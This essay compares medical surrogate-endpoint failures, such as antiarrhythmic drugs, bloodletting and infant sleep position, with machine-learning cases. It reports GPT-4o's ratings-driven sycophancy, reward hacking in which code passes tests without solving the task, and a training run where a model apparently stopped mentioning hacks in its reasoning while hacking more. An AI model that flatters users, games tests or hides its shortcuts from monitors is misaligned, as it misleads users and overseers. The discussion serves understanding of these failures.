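The investigators did not know why. A common explanation is that the drugs suppress stray beats but also slow the heart's electrical impulse. They block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, and the impulse needs these channels to spread through the muscle. In muscle that is scarred or short of oxygen, a slow impulse can circle back and set off the same tissue again, which can start a fatal rhythm. If this is right, the action that suppressed the extra beats also caused the deaths, and a doctor who raised the dose until the recording looked clean also raised the risk of death.

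The trial can't show which of two explanations is right. Extra beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, like the stains on a smoker's fingers, so suppressing them prevents no deaths. Or suppressing them may prevent some deaths while the drugs cause many more. The investigators then tested a third drug that suppressed extra beats, moricizine, against placebo or no treatment. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. In the later, longer phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia with moricizine and 42 without, so patients who survived the first two weeks didn't benefit either.

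A doctor outside the trial could hardly have noticed the harm. Among twenty such patients, he would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them, and a death after a heart attack is not surprising. He would also have underestimated the harm or missed it if he had compared his patients with those in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that only 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a low rate compared with those studies. One possible reason is that patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress have healthier hearts to begin with.

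Money may have helped the practice to spread. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* also discusses Holman's argument that the case was one of massive sponsorship bias by the drug industry. Such bias would help to explain why doctors trusted the surrogate for so long.

The result applies to people like those in the trial. Guidelines still allow flecainide for patients whose hearts are otherwise sound. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the warning too far, to kinds of heart disease the trial didn't cover. A surrogate can also make a good treatment look bad. Beta-blockers weaken the heart's contraction, which would seem to harm a patient with heart failure. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes their wide use for that condition to unexpected trial results.

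### Training toward a learned reward

Developers of language models rely on surrogates because people can't judge millions of answers by hand. In a standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. The score is the surrogate, and people's actual preference is the outcome the developers want. Doctors in the arrhythmia trial tried a few drugs and doses until the extra beats went away, and training does the same kind of search far more thoroughly.

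In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this search goes too far. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its judgments of 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

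They pushed in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the weights of the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's with a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. Its square root is d. For best-of-n sampling,

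$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. These formulas fitted the gold reward R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the improvement later reverses. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives a peak at

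$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

At twice that distance the gold reward is back where it started, and beyond it the answers are worse than those of the untrained model. For reinforcement learning the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. The score from the small reward model mostly keeps rising all the while, so a developer who sees only that score gets no warning.

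Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one checked only against the data used to choose it.

Noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose that its score is the true quality plus independent random error, both following the bell curve. Then an answer that scores x above average is on average better than average by only

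$$x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This is regression to the mean again, with the fraction of the score's variance that comes from true quality in place of r. If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, so true quality would keep rising with the score, but half as fast.

Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality breaks down for unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It will keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even after extra length stops improving them. They think failures of this kind cause most of the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, since they should score unfamiliar answers more accurately. A penalty for moving away from the original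 model had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the best gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same problem occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers standing in for true quality. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

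More preference data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable gain grows only about as fast as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%. In one typical experiment this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, against 57.1% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two curves. With either curve, the practical advice is to let the model move further only as the data grow, and then only slowly. The paper also cites work in which combining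 several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

In these experiments, scores from a trusted judge, the gold reward, revealed the gap, just as counting deaths did in the arrhythmia trial. But deaths were the real outcome in that trial, whereas the gold reward is itself a surrogate for human preference, and people can prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The cases also differ because optimizing a learned reward brings a real improvement at first, which too much optimization then destroys, while the heart drugs never showed such a benefit. A developer who occasionally checks against better judgments can therefore stop optimizing near the peak.

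### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had begun praising almost any idea and even supporting users' delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

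OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for the update, the company added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The routine tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly call it flattery, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

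OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The surrogate here was users' approval, and the real outcome was whether ChatGPT served them well, which sometimes means telling them they are wrong. The A/B test was a controlled comparison and may well have measured approval correctly, since users probably did prefer the new version when they rated it. A larger test with the same ratings would only have confirmed that preference.

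The cause is less certain than with the heart drugs. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no ablation, so the thumbs-up reward is only a plausible cause.

Nobody measured the harm either, so there is no count of misled users to compare with the 63 deaths. The problem was also discovered much faster, because users could see the flattery and complain about it. When a patient died on flecainide, his doctor had no particular reason to suspect the drug. OpenAI could also restore the old model for everyone.

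### Shortcuts that disappeared from view

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good grade instead of doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Here the measured result is how often the reasoning mentions such shortcuts, and the real outcome is how often the model takes them.

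Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

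If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the words would have thought the model was cheating far less, when it was probably cheating more.

Google found the gap because it also examined the solutions. The penalty probably caused the decline in talk of hacking, because such talk stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading. However, these were single runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any released model.

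Flecainide changed the heart itself, and the recording of the heartbeat was accurate. In Google's run, the penalty changed the record of the behaviour more than it changed the behaviour. The medical equivalent would be a drug that left the extra beats alone and interfered with the recorder. This problem is easier to fix than the one with the heart drugs, because developers can choose not to train on the model's reasoning and keep it as a check. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

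### A coding test that wore out

For some time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether AI models could do a programmer's work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets the project's code and a description of a real problem and has to write a fix, which automated tests then check. Passing these tests is a surrogate for the real outcome, which is useful work on software, including software the model has never seen.

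OpenAI published the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that the scores were a strong signal of progress at first, but that it no longer recommends the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

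Memory raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but a model that remembers the original fix may also pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes. A difference between two high-scoring models may therefore reflect what they remember more than how well they program.

Even with sound tests and unfamiliar problems, the surrogate would leave out a good deal. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, considered it one of the best public tests of coding agents but noted that it consists of simple bug fixes in well-known projects. Fixes that pass may also be clumsy or break the project's conventions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, tested this with four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project. They came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, which account for 95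 of its 500 tasks, and reviewed fixes by five AI models along with the original human ones. They would have rejected many of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests. Including the human fixes was sensible, because a maintainer may reject even a fix that the project once accepted. The study had only four reviewers, however, and the newest of the AI models dated from 2025.

The comparison with the heart drugs is weakest here, because suppressing extra beats was associated with more deaths, whereas models that scored higher on SWE-bench Verified were generally better programmers, even if the scores overstated their ability. The less of the real outcome a check covers, the more a pass overstates success. Automated tests cover only part of what a maintainer wants, but a computer-checked proof covers nearly everything a mathematician needs to know about whether a theorem is true.

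## Whether a missing theory was to blame

Doctors who prescribed flecainide after heart attacks could explain why it ought to save lives, which helped them trust a drug that killed people. Most of the other failed treatments in this history also came with a theory, and bloodletting had several. These cases count against the view that practices go wrong because nobody has a theory of why they work.

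### The theories behind bloodletting

Ancient Greek doctors taught that the body contains four fluids, or humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), and that health was a balance among them. They saw many fevers and inflammations as signs of too much blood, so a doctor who opened a vein believed he was removing the cause of the disease. Galen, a Greek physician in second-century Rome, gave the theory the form that European doctors used for well over a thousand years. He also gave rules for how much blood to take, depending on the patient's age and strength and on the season.

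Doctors could use humoral theory to explain any outcome of bleeding after the fact, but the theory never predicted when bleeding would fail. If the patient recovered, they said bleeding had restored the balance of his humors, and if he died, they said he had been bled too late, too little or from the wrong vein. In the sixteenth century, doctors argued bitterly over whether to bleed a pleurisy patient on the painful side or the opposite one, but both sides agreed that he needed bleeding.

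Still, the theory can't have been the main reason bloodletting lasted, because bloodletting outlived it. In 1628 William Harvey published his evidence that blood circulates, which contradicted Galen's view that the body constantly makes new blood and uses it up. Harvey still approved of bloodletting, as did nearly everyone else. Rush later justified it by overexcited blood vessels and Broussais by inflamed organs. Doctors who kept the treatment through so many changes of theory probably believed in it for other reasons, mainly the recoveries they had seen. Theory did affect the dose, though. Broussais's doctrine was a major reason France imported leeches by the million.

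### Doctors who did without theory

From about the third century BC, a school of doctors called the Empiricists rejected theories of this kind. They argued with the Rationalists, who held that a doctor must reason from the hidden causes of disease. The Roman writer Celsus set out both positions in the first century AD.

The Rationalists argued that nobody can know how to treat a disease without knowing where it comes from, and that experience is no help with a disease nobody has seen before. The Empiricists replied that the endless disagreement among theorists showed hidden causes to be unknowable, and that patients recovered under doctors with opposite theories. They said that what relieves a disease is what matters, and that farmers and ships' pilots learn by practice. They relied on their own observations and other doctors' reports, and for an unfamiliar disease they tried whatever had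 worked in a similar one. LeCun makes a similar argument when he defends engineers who build first and explain later.

Galen wrote in *On the Sects*, an introduction for students, that the Rationalists and Empiricists generally used the same treatments for the same diseases and argued only about how doctors discover them. If a lack of theory had been the fault, the Empiricists' treatments should have been worse. Both schools bled patients, the Rationalists to remove what they saw as an excess of blood, and the Empiricists because they remembered patients with the same signs who had got better after bleeding. Neither compared bled patients with similar ones who had not been bled, so both mistook natural recovery for an effect of the treatment.

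### Lemons, limes and tinned meat

Doctors had the right remedy for scurvy and then lost it. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of his ship on a voyage to the East Indies, and they stayed much healthier than the crews of the accompanying ships. Lind's comparison of 1747 also supported the remedy. But Lind thought scurvy came from damp air that blocked perspiration. He recommended heating the juice to concentrate it so that it would keep. Heating destroys much of the vitamin C, but nothing in his theory gave him reason to expect that it would make the juice less effective.

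Other doctors thought scurvy was a kind of rotting and favoured an infusion of malt, which they believed would counter it by fermenting in the gut. Captain Cook carried malt and praised it. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice routinely only in 1795, and scurvy became rare in the fleet within a few years.

In the nineteenth century many doctors believed that the acid in lemons cured scurvy. Lind's results counted against this, since he had given one pair of sailors vinegar and another dilute sulphuric acid, and neither pair did nearly as well as the one that ate citrus. But the acid theory implied that limes were as good as lemons, and in the 1860s the navy switched to limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. Almost nobody noticed a difference, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

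The crews of a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 drank lime juice all winter but still got scurvy. Some doctors concluded that citrus had never prevented the disease and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. On Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, in 1901–04, the doctors carefully inspected the tins, and the men still got scurvy. The explanation became clear only after two Norwegian researchers, Holst and Frølich, gave guinea pigs scurvy through their diet in 1907, which made it possible to test foods one at a time. During the First World War, Harriette Chick's group in London found that lime juice was only about a quarter as strong as lemon juice against scurvy.

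A false theory did more damage here than having no theory might have done. Someone who didn't know why lemons worked would have had less reason to assume that limes would work too. Short voyages also contributed, because they hid the limes' failure for years.

### Babies laid on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome, or SIDS, is a baby's death that investigators cannot explain. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) compared what British parents could read about sleeping positions between 1940 and 2002 with the evidence available at the time.

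In 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, noticed that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were found face down, although babies at the time usually slept in other positions. A campaign against front sleeping followed, and its advice was correct. The next year a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets or a rubber sheet and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also saw that babies moved when something blocked their breathing. The campaign soon ended. Woolley's findings were decent evidence against suffocation as the mechanism, but they did not contradict Abramson's observation that most of the dead babies had been face down.

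Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, one of the most widely read books on the subject, recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock argued in 1958 that a baby on his back is more likely to choke if he vomits, and may also flatten one side of his head. Many other authors repeated this. Gilbert and colleagues examined 83 books and pamphlets, of which the earliest to favour the front position dates from 1943 and the latest from 1988. They found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale vomit more often.

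The evidence of harm came from case–control studies, which compared how babies who died had slept with how living babies from the same area slept. By 1970 there were two. Their pooled results give odds of SIDS 2.93 times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Nobody pooled them at the time, and no new study appeared until 1986, although several teams had collected data. By 1991, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), researchers in nine countries and territories had reported the same pattern. Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign that November. In the countries that changed their advice, SIDS typically fell by 50 to 70%.

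Gilbert and colleagues estimate that harmful advice killed 11,000 babies in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, nearly twelve a week, and at least 50,000 in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. For England and Wales, they assumed that without the advice the SIDS rate would have been 0.6 deaths per thousand births throughout, as it was in the year after the campaign. This attributes the whole fall in deaths to sleeping position, and they call the estimate crude. A review in 1970 probably wouldn't have persuaded everybody either, because the confidence interval was so wide. But deaths fell so fast, in so many countries, that the advice almost certainly killed thousands.

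The advice also made front sleeping look less harmful than it was, because low-risk families are more likely to follow advice. Suppose that front sleeping makes death four times as likely, and that half of all families have three times the risk of the other half for unrelated reasons. If 80% of low-risk families and 40% of high-risk families put their babies on their fronts, those babies will die only 2.7 times as often as the others. If the advice is reversed and the same shares use the back position instead, the figure becomes 6. In the real studies, it rose similarly, from 2.95 before the advice changed to 6.91 afterwards.

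### The cases side by side

| | No controlled evidence | Controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **No theory** | Bloodletting by the ancient Empiricists: useless or harmful, and it lasted | The gated Transformer component: works |
| **False theory** | Bloodletting for an excess of blood: useless or harmful, and it lasted. Limes in place of lemons: a weaker remedy | Lind's citrus: works. Tying the mammary arteries: surgeons dropped it after two sham-controlled trials. Front sleeping after 1970: harmful, and it lasted 20 more years |
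| **Sound theory** | Insulin for diabetes in 1922: works | Vitamin C for scurvy: works |

These cases are hand-picked, so counting them proves nothing, and the studies of sleeping position were weaker than the trials listed with them. Still, doctors with a false theory and doctors with none kept the same bad practice, and neither group had compared results with and without it. Doctors didn't need such a comparison for insulin because children with severe diabetes had always died before it, and visibly recovered on it.

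Putting babies to sleep on their fronts is the exception, because comparisons existed. Each was small, nobody combined their results, and the plausible idea that babies could choke on their backs made the question look settled.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Some philosophers nevertheless think comparisons are not enough. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence both that the cause and the effect are correlated in the right way and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

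A deliberately provocative trial in the *British Medical Journal* in 2001 supports those who blame a missing theory. Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections years earlier, divided them at random, and had somebody pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and chance would rarely produce such differences. Hardly anybody concluded that prayer works backwards in time, and Bayes' rule shows why they were right. A successful trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that a treatment works by 0.80/0.05, or 16. If what we know about causes puts the chance at one in a million beforehand, the trial raises it to only about 16 in a million.

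The main objection is that people have often been right to act without knowing the mechanism. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime before they examined women in labour. The death rate in his maternity clinic fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he had no mechanism they found credible. Russo and Williamson count this as support for requiring a mechanism, since doctors accepted the claim only once germ theory explained it. But that doesn't show doctors were right to wait, and women died in the meantime. Parents also didn't need to know why sleeping on the front was dangerous before they stopped putting babies to sleep that way. Gilbert and colleagues think it probably makes babies harder to rouse and weakens their control of breathing.

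Critics also point out that mechanisms are easy to invent, as with an excess of blood or choking on vomit. Defenders answer that they ask for evidence that some mechanism exists, not for a story about it or knowledge of its details. A large, well-run randomized trial already provides much of that evidence, because it leaves few other explanations for the difference in outcomes. Read this way, the thesis is hard to refute but demands little more than a good trial. The strong version, that doctors must know how a treatment works, would have blocked too many good treatments to be a sensible rule.

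### What a sound theory adds to a good trial

A trial shows what happened to the people in it, under the conditions of the trial. Anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere needs to know what the effect depends on. If it depends on some factor z, such as age or scarring of the heart, the average effect in a new group is

$$\text{effect in the new group} = \sum_z \text{effect}(z) \times \text{share of the new group with } z$$

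The arithmetic is easy once somebody has picked the right z. A trial can't test every candidate for z, but a sound theory narrows them down. For example, the theory that flecainide is dangerous because it slows the impulse in damaged muscle gives doctors a reason to expect less danger in patients with healthy hearts.

Scurvy shows the difference most clearly. A perfect trial of fresh lemon juice would have left limes and boiled juice untested. Both should have worked under the acid theory, whereas under the vitamin theory both should be weaker, and some foods that aren't acidic, such as fresh potatoes, should prevent the disease. So a theory is useful mostly outside the tested conditions, which is also where a false one does the most harm.

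### Batch normalization and its explanation

Deep learning has its own version of Lind's lemons. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a component that became standard in image-recognition networks. During training a network processes examples in small batches. For each number x that a unit computes, the component takes the mean μ and variance σ² over the batch and replaces x with y:

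$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can restore the old scale if that works better. With the change, one leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained this by "internal covariate shift". Whenever training changes the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Batch normalization should speed up learning because it holds the mean and variance of those inputs steady. The explanation was plausible, and researchers widely accepted it.

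Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing each layer's inputs. They trained three versions of an image network: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added straight after each normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and its distribution changed at every training step, so the next layer's inputs were never stable. If stability explained the benefit, the noise should have removed it. Instead, the noisy version trained almost as well as the version with normalization alone, and much better than the plain network, whose inputs were more stable. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so it was strong enough to matter.

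However, each later normalization layer removes some of the noise added before it, so batch normalization might help a network tolerate shifting inputs even though it doesn't need to keep them still. But Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift a second way. They computed the direction in which a layer's weights were about to move, then updated all the earlier layers and computed it again. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two directions should have agreed more closely with it than without it, but they often agreed less. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear units, there was almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, the two directions were nearly unrelated, yet the network learned far better.

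They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so that training can safely take larger steps. The evidence for this explanation is mixed too. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measured the curvature of the error for networks of several depths. Removing batch normalization made the error surface rougher in networks of 32 and 38 layers, as the new explanation predicts, but smoother in a 20-layer network. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample to one of the mathematical results in the 2018 paper, using a single unit and three data points. Its title goes too far, because one counterexample shows only that the benefit isn't guaranteed.

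Textbooks still teach the original account. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target". *Machine Learning* (2025) says only that the shift may cause trouble. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) also reports the smoothing account and calls the two complementary, which gives the older one more credit than it deserves.

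Batch normalization works whichever explanation is right. But Santurkar and colleagues also tried simpler ways of rescaling, which let the inputs shift even more than in a plain network. Under the 2015 explanation, these should have failed. Instead, they performed about as well as batch normalization, and one did better in the 25-layer network.

### Where deep-learning theory stands

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that a real theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They want it to predict measurable averages, such as the final error, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

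Some of what exists is impressive. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped error with curvature λ, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance x from the minimum by a constant:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

If λ is greater than 2/η, the constant is below −1 and the steps overshoot further each time, so training ought to fail. In real networks, when every training step uses all the data, the largest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays there while the network keeps learning. Theorists have since worked out that the overshooting pushes the weights toward flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. Calculations based on this explanation closely match the paths real networks take, but they do not yet fully cover the random batches and adaptive optimizers that practitioners use.

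Other regularities still lack a theory. A model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and weights, and they use such curves to plan large training runs. But nobody can reliably predict from first principles how steep the curve will be, so developers extrapolate from the pattern alone.

Theory already guides practice in the choice of learning rates for large models. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model is wrong for a big one, and tuning the big one directly is very expensive. Theorists asked how each setting must scale so that an infinitely wide network neither blows up nor stops learning new features. They write the learning rate as

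$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c}$$

and derive the exponent c, along with matching rules for the initial weights. Under the resulting recipe, called μP, the best η₀ stays nearly the same at every width, so developers can find it on a cheap model and reuse it on a large one. This is what the navy lacked when it went from lemons to limes, a reason to expect that a result will carry over. The reason is incomplete, because the derivation concerns infinite width and doesn't explain why the best value settles so quickly in networks of ordinary size.

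*Quick paper review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, accepts that some theory will come but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It says the field has produced little of practical use, with μP the notable exception, and adds that people can also find such rules through experiments or toy models. This is a fair objection to giving theory the credit for such rules, but a rule supported by both a derivation and experiments is safer to extend to a model ten times larger than a rule supported by experiments alone.

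Researchers disagreed in much the same way three years earlier, in a survey by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*. Zachary Lipton said that theory had not even caught up with the practice of 2014. Kyunghyun Cho replied that understanding had come first in at least one case, since researchers spent the 1990s studying why the training signal fades on its way back through many layers, and the shortcut connections in today's networks address that problem. Preetum Nakkiran thought that practitioners' ability to guess what a change will do is a partial understanding, though not a mathematical one.

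Max Welling was not too worried about understanding every detail, as long as people can certify a system for the domains where they want to use it. He said he boards airplanes without a clue how their software works. Such certification is controlled testing without a theory. It is a reasonable basis for trust when engineers can list the conditions a system will face, but they can't do that for a chatbot that has to respond to whatever people type.

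## How often accepted practices fail when they are tested

Bloodletting, mercury and flecainide are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often accepted practices fail. Estimating that rate requires counting the successes too. Doctors have done such counts for medical reversals, which are findings, usually from randomized trials, that an established treatment is no better than doing less or than the treatment it replaced.

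### Two counts of medical reversals

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. The established practice was no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of these (40%) and better in 138 (38%). The other 79 (22%) were inconclusive. Established practices therefore failed in about half of the tests that gave a clear result.

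Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the count to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* for 2003–2017 and to later years of the *New England Journal*. They found 396 reversals in 3,017 randomized trials, or 13%. This is far lower than 40%, mostly because 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, and a trial can't reverse a practice that nobody has adopted yet.

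| | Prasad, 2013 | Herrera-Perez, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles or trials about a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 |
| Those that tested an established practice | 363 | 1,644 |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 |
| Reversals as a share of all | 11% | 13% |
| Reversals as a share of tests of established practices | 40% | 24% |

The two counts still differ in the last row, which is the relevant one here. One likely reason is that Herrera-Perez and colleagues called a practice established if guidelines recommended it or if there was any evidence of its use outside trials. By that standard, more than half of their trials tested established practices, compared with 27% of Prasad's articles. Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded to the journal's reviewers that this definition might be too permissive. It probably let in some fairly new treatments, and new treatments do well in these journals. In Prasad's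 count, 77% of the articles on new practices found them better than the existing ones.

Even the 24% includes some practices that probably work, because a trial with 80% power misses one in five effective treatments. To guard against this, the team looked for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, and dropped 19 apparent reversals that a review contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive about 109, and the team found no review for 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share of tests of established practices that ended in reversal from 24% to 13%. The confirmations aren't fully independent, because each review had to include the trial in question.

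A reversal can also mean different things. In one trial, people with wearable activity trackers lost less weight than people without them. But when a trial compared two established treatments, the team counted a reversal if the more expensive one was no better, even though patients might do well on either.

### How few treatments have good evidence

*Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) counted treatments rather than journal articles. It used a random 35% of the reviews published from 2008 to early 2021 by Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews. In that sample, reviewers had compared 1,567 treatments with a placebo, no treatment or usual care and graded the quality of the evidence. Only 87 of these treatments (5.6%) had high-quality evidence of a benefit on the main outcome and were also judged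 effective by the reviewers.

The full title ends with "according to high quality evidence", and it would be false without those words. Only 158 of the treatments had high-quality evidence on their main outcome, and 106 of those (67%) showed a significant benefit. So the 5.6% is low mostly because good evidence is rare. Reviewers using a looser standard judged at least one treatment effective in 48.5% of 852 Cochrane reviews from 2010 and early 2011, according to *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*. They also judged the evidence for at least one treatment insufficient in 58% of the reviews.

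Researchers study harm less than benefit. The reviews in Howick's sample included data on harm for only 577 of the 1,567 treatments, and 127 of those had a significant harmful effect. A doctor who says one of the other 990 is at least safe is relying on experience, which reveals little about uncommon harms.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Doctors have routinely given beta-blockers, which weaken the heart's contraction, to heart attack patients since the 1980s, after controlled trials found that the drugs saved lives. But Munkhaugen, Kristensen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* that those trials came before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and before modern preventive drugs. Patients now survive heart attacks with less damage, so a drug that protects a damaged heart may help them less.

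In August 2025 two large trials seemed to produce conflicting results. One of them, REBOOT, assigned about 8,000 heart attack patients in Spain and Italy to receive a beta-blocker or no beta-blocker, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025). None had heart failure, and all had an ejection fraction above 40%, meaning the heart's main chamber pumped out more than 40% of its blood with each beat. The drugs did not reduce the combined rate of death, another heart attack and hospital admission for heart failure.

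BETAMI–DANBLOCK, which merged a Norwegian and a Danish trial, did find a benefit from beta-blockers. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) reports that 14.2% of 2,783 patients on beta-blockers died or had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of 2,791 patients not taking them. Most of the difference was in new heart attacks, which occurred in 5.0% of patients on beta-blockers and 6.7% of the others. Death rates were similar, at 4.2% and 4.4% respectively.

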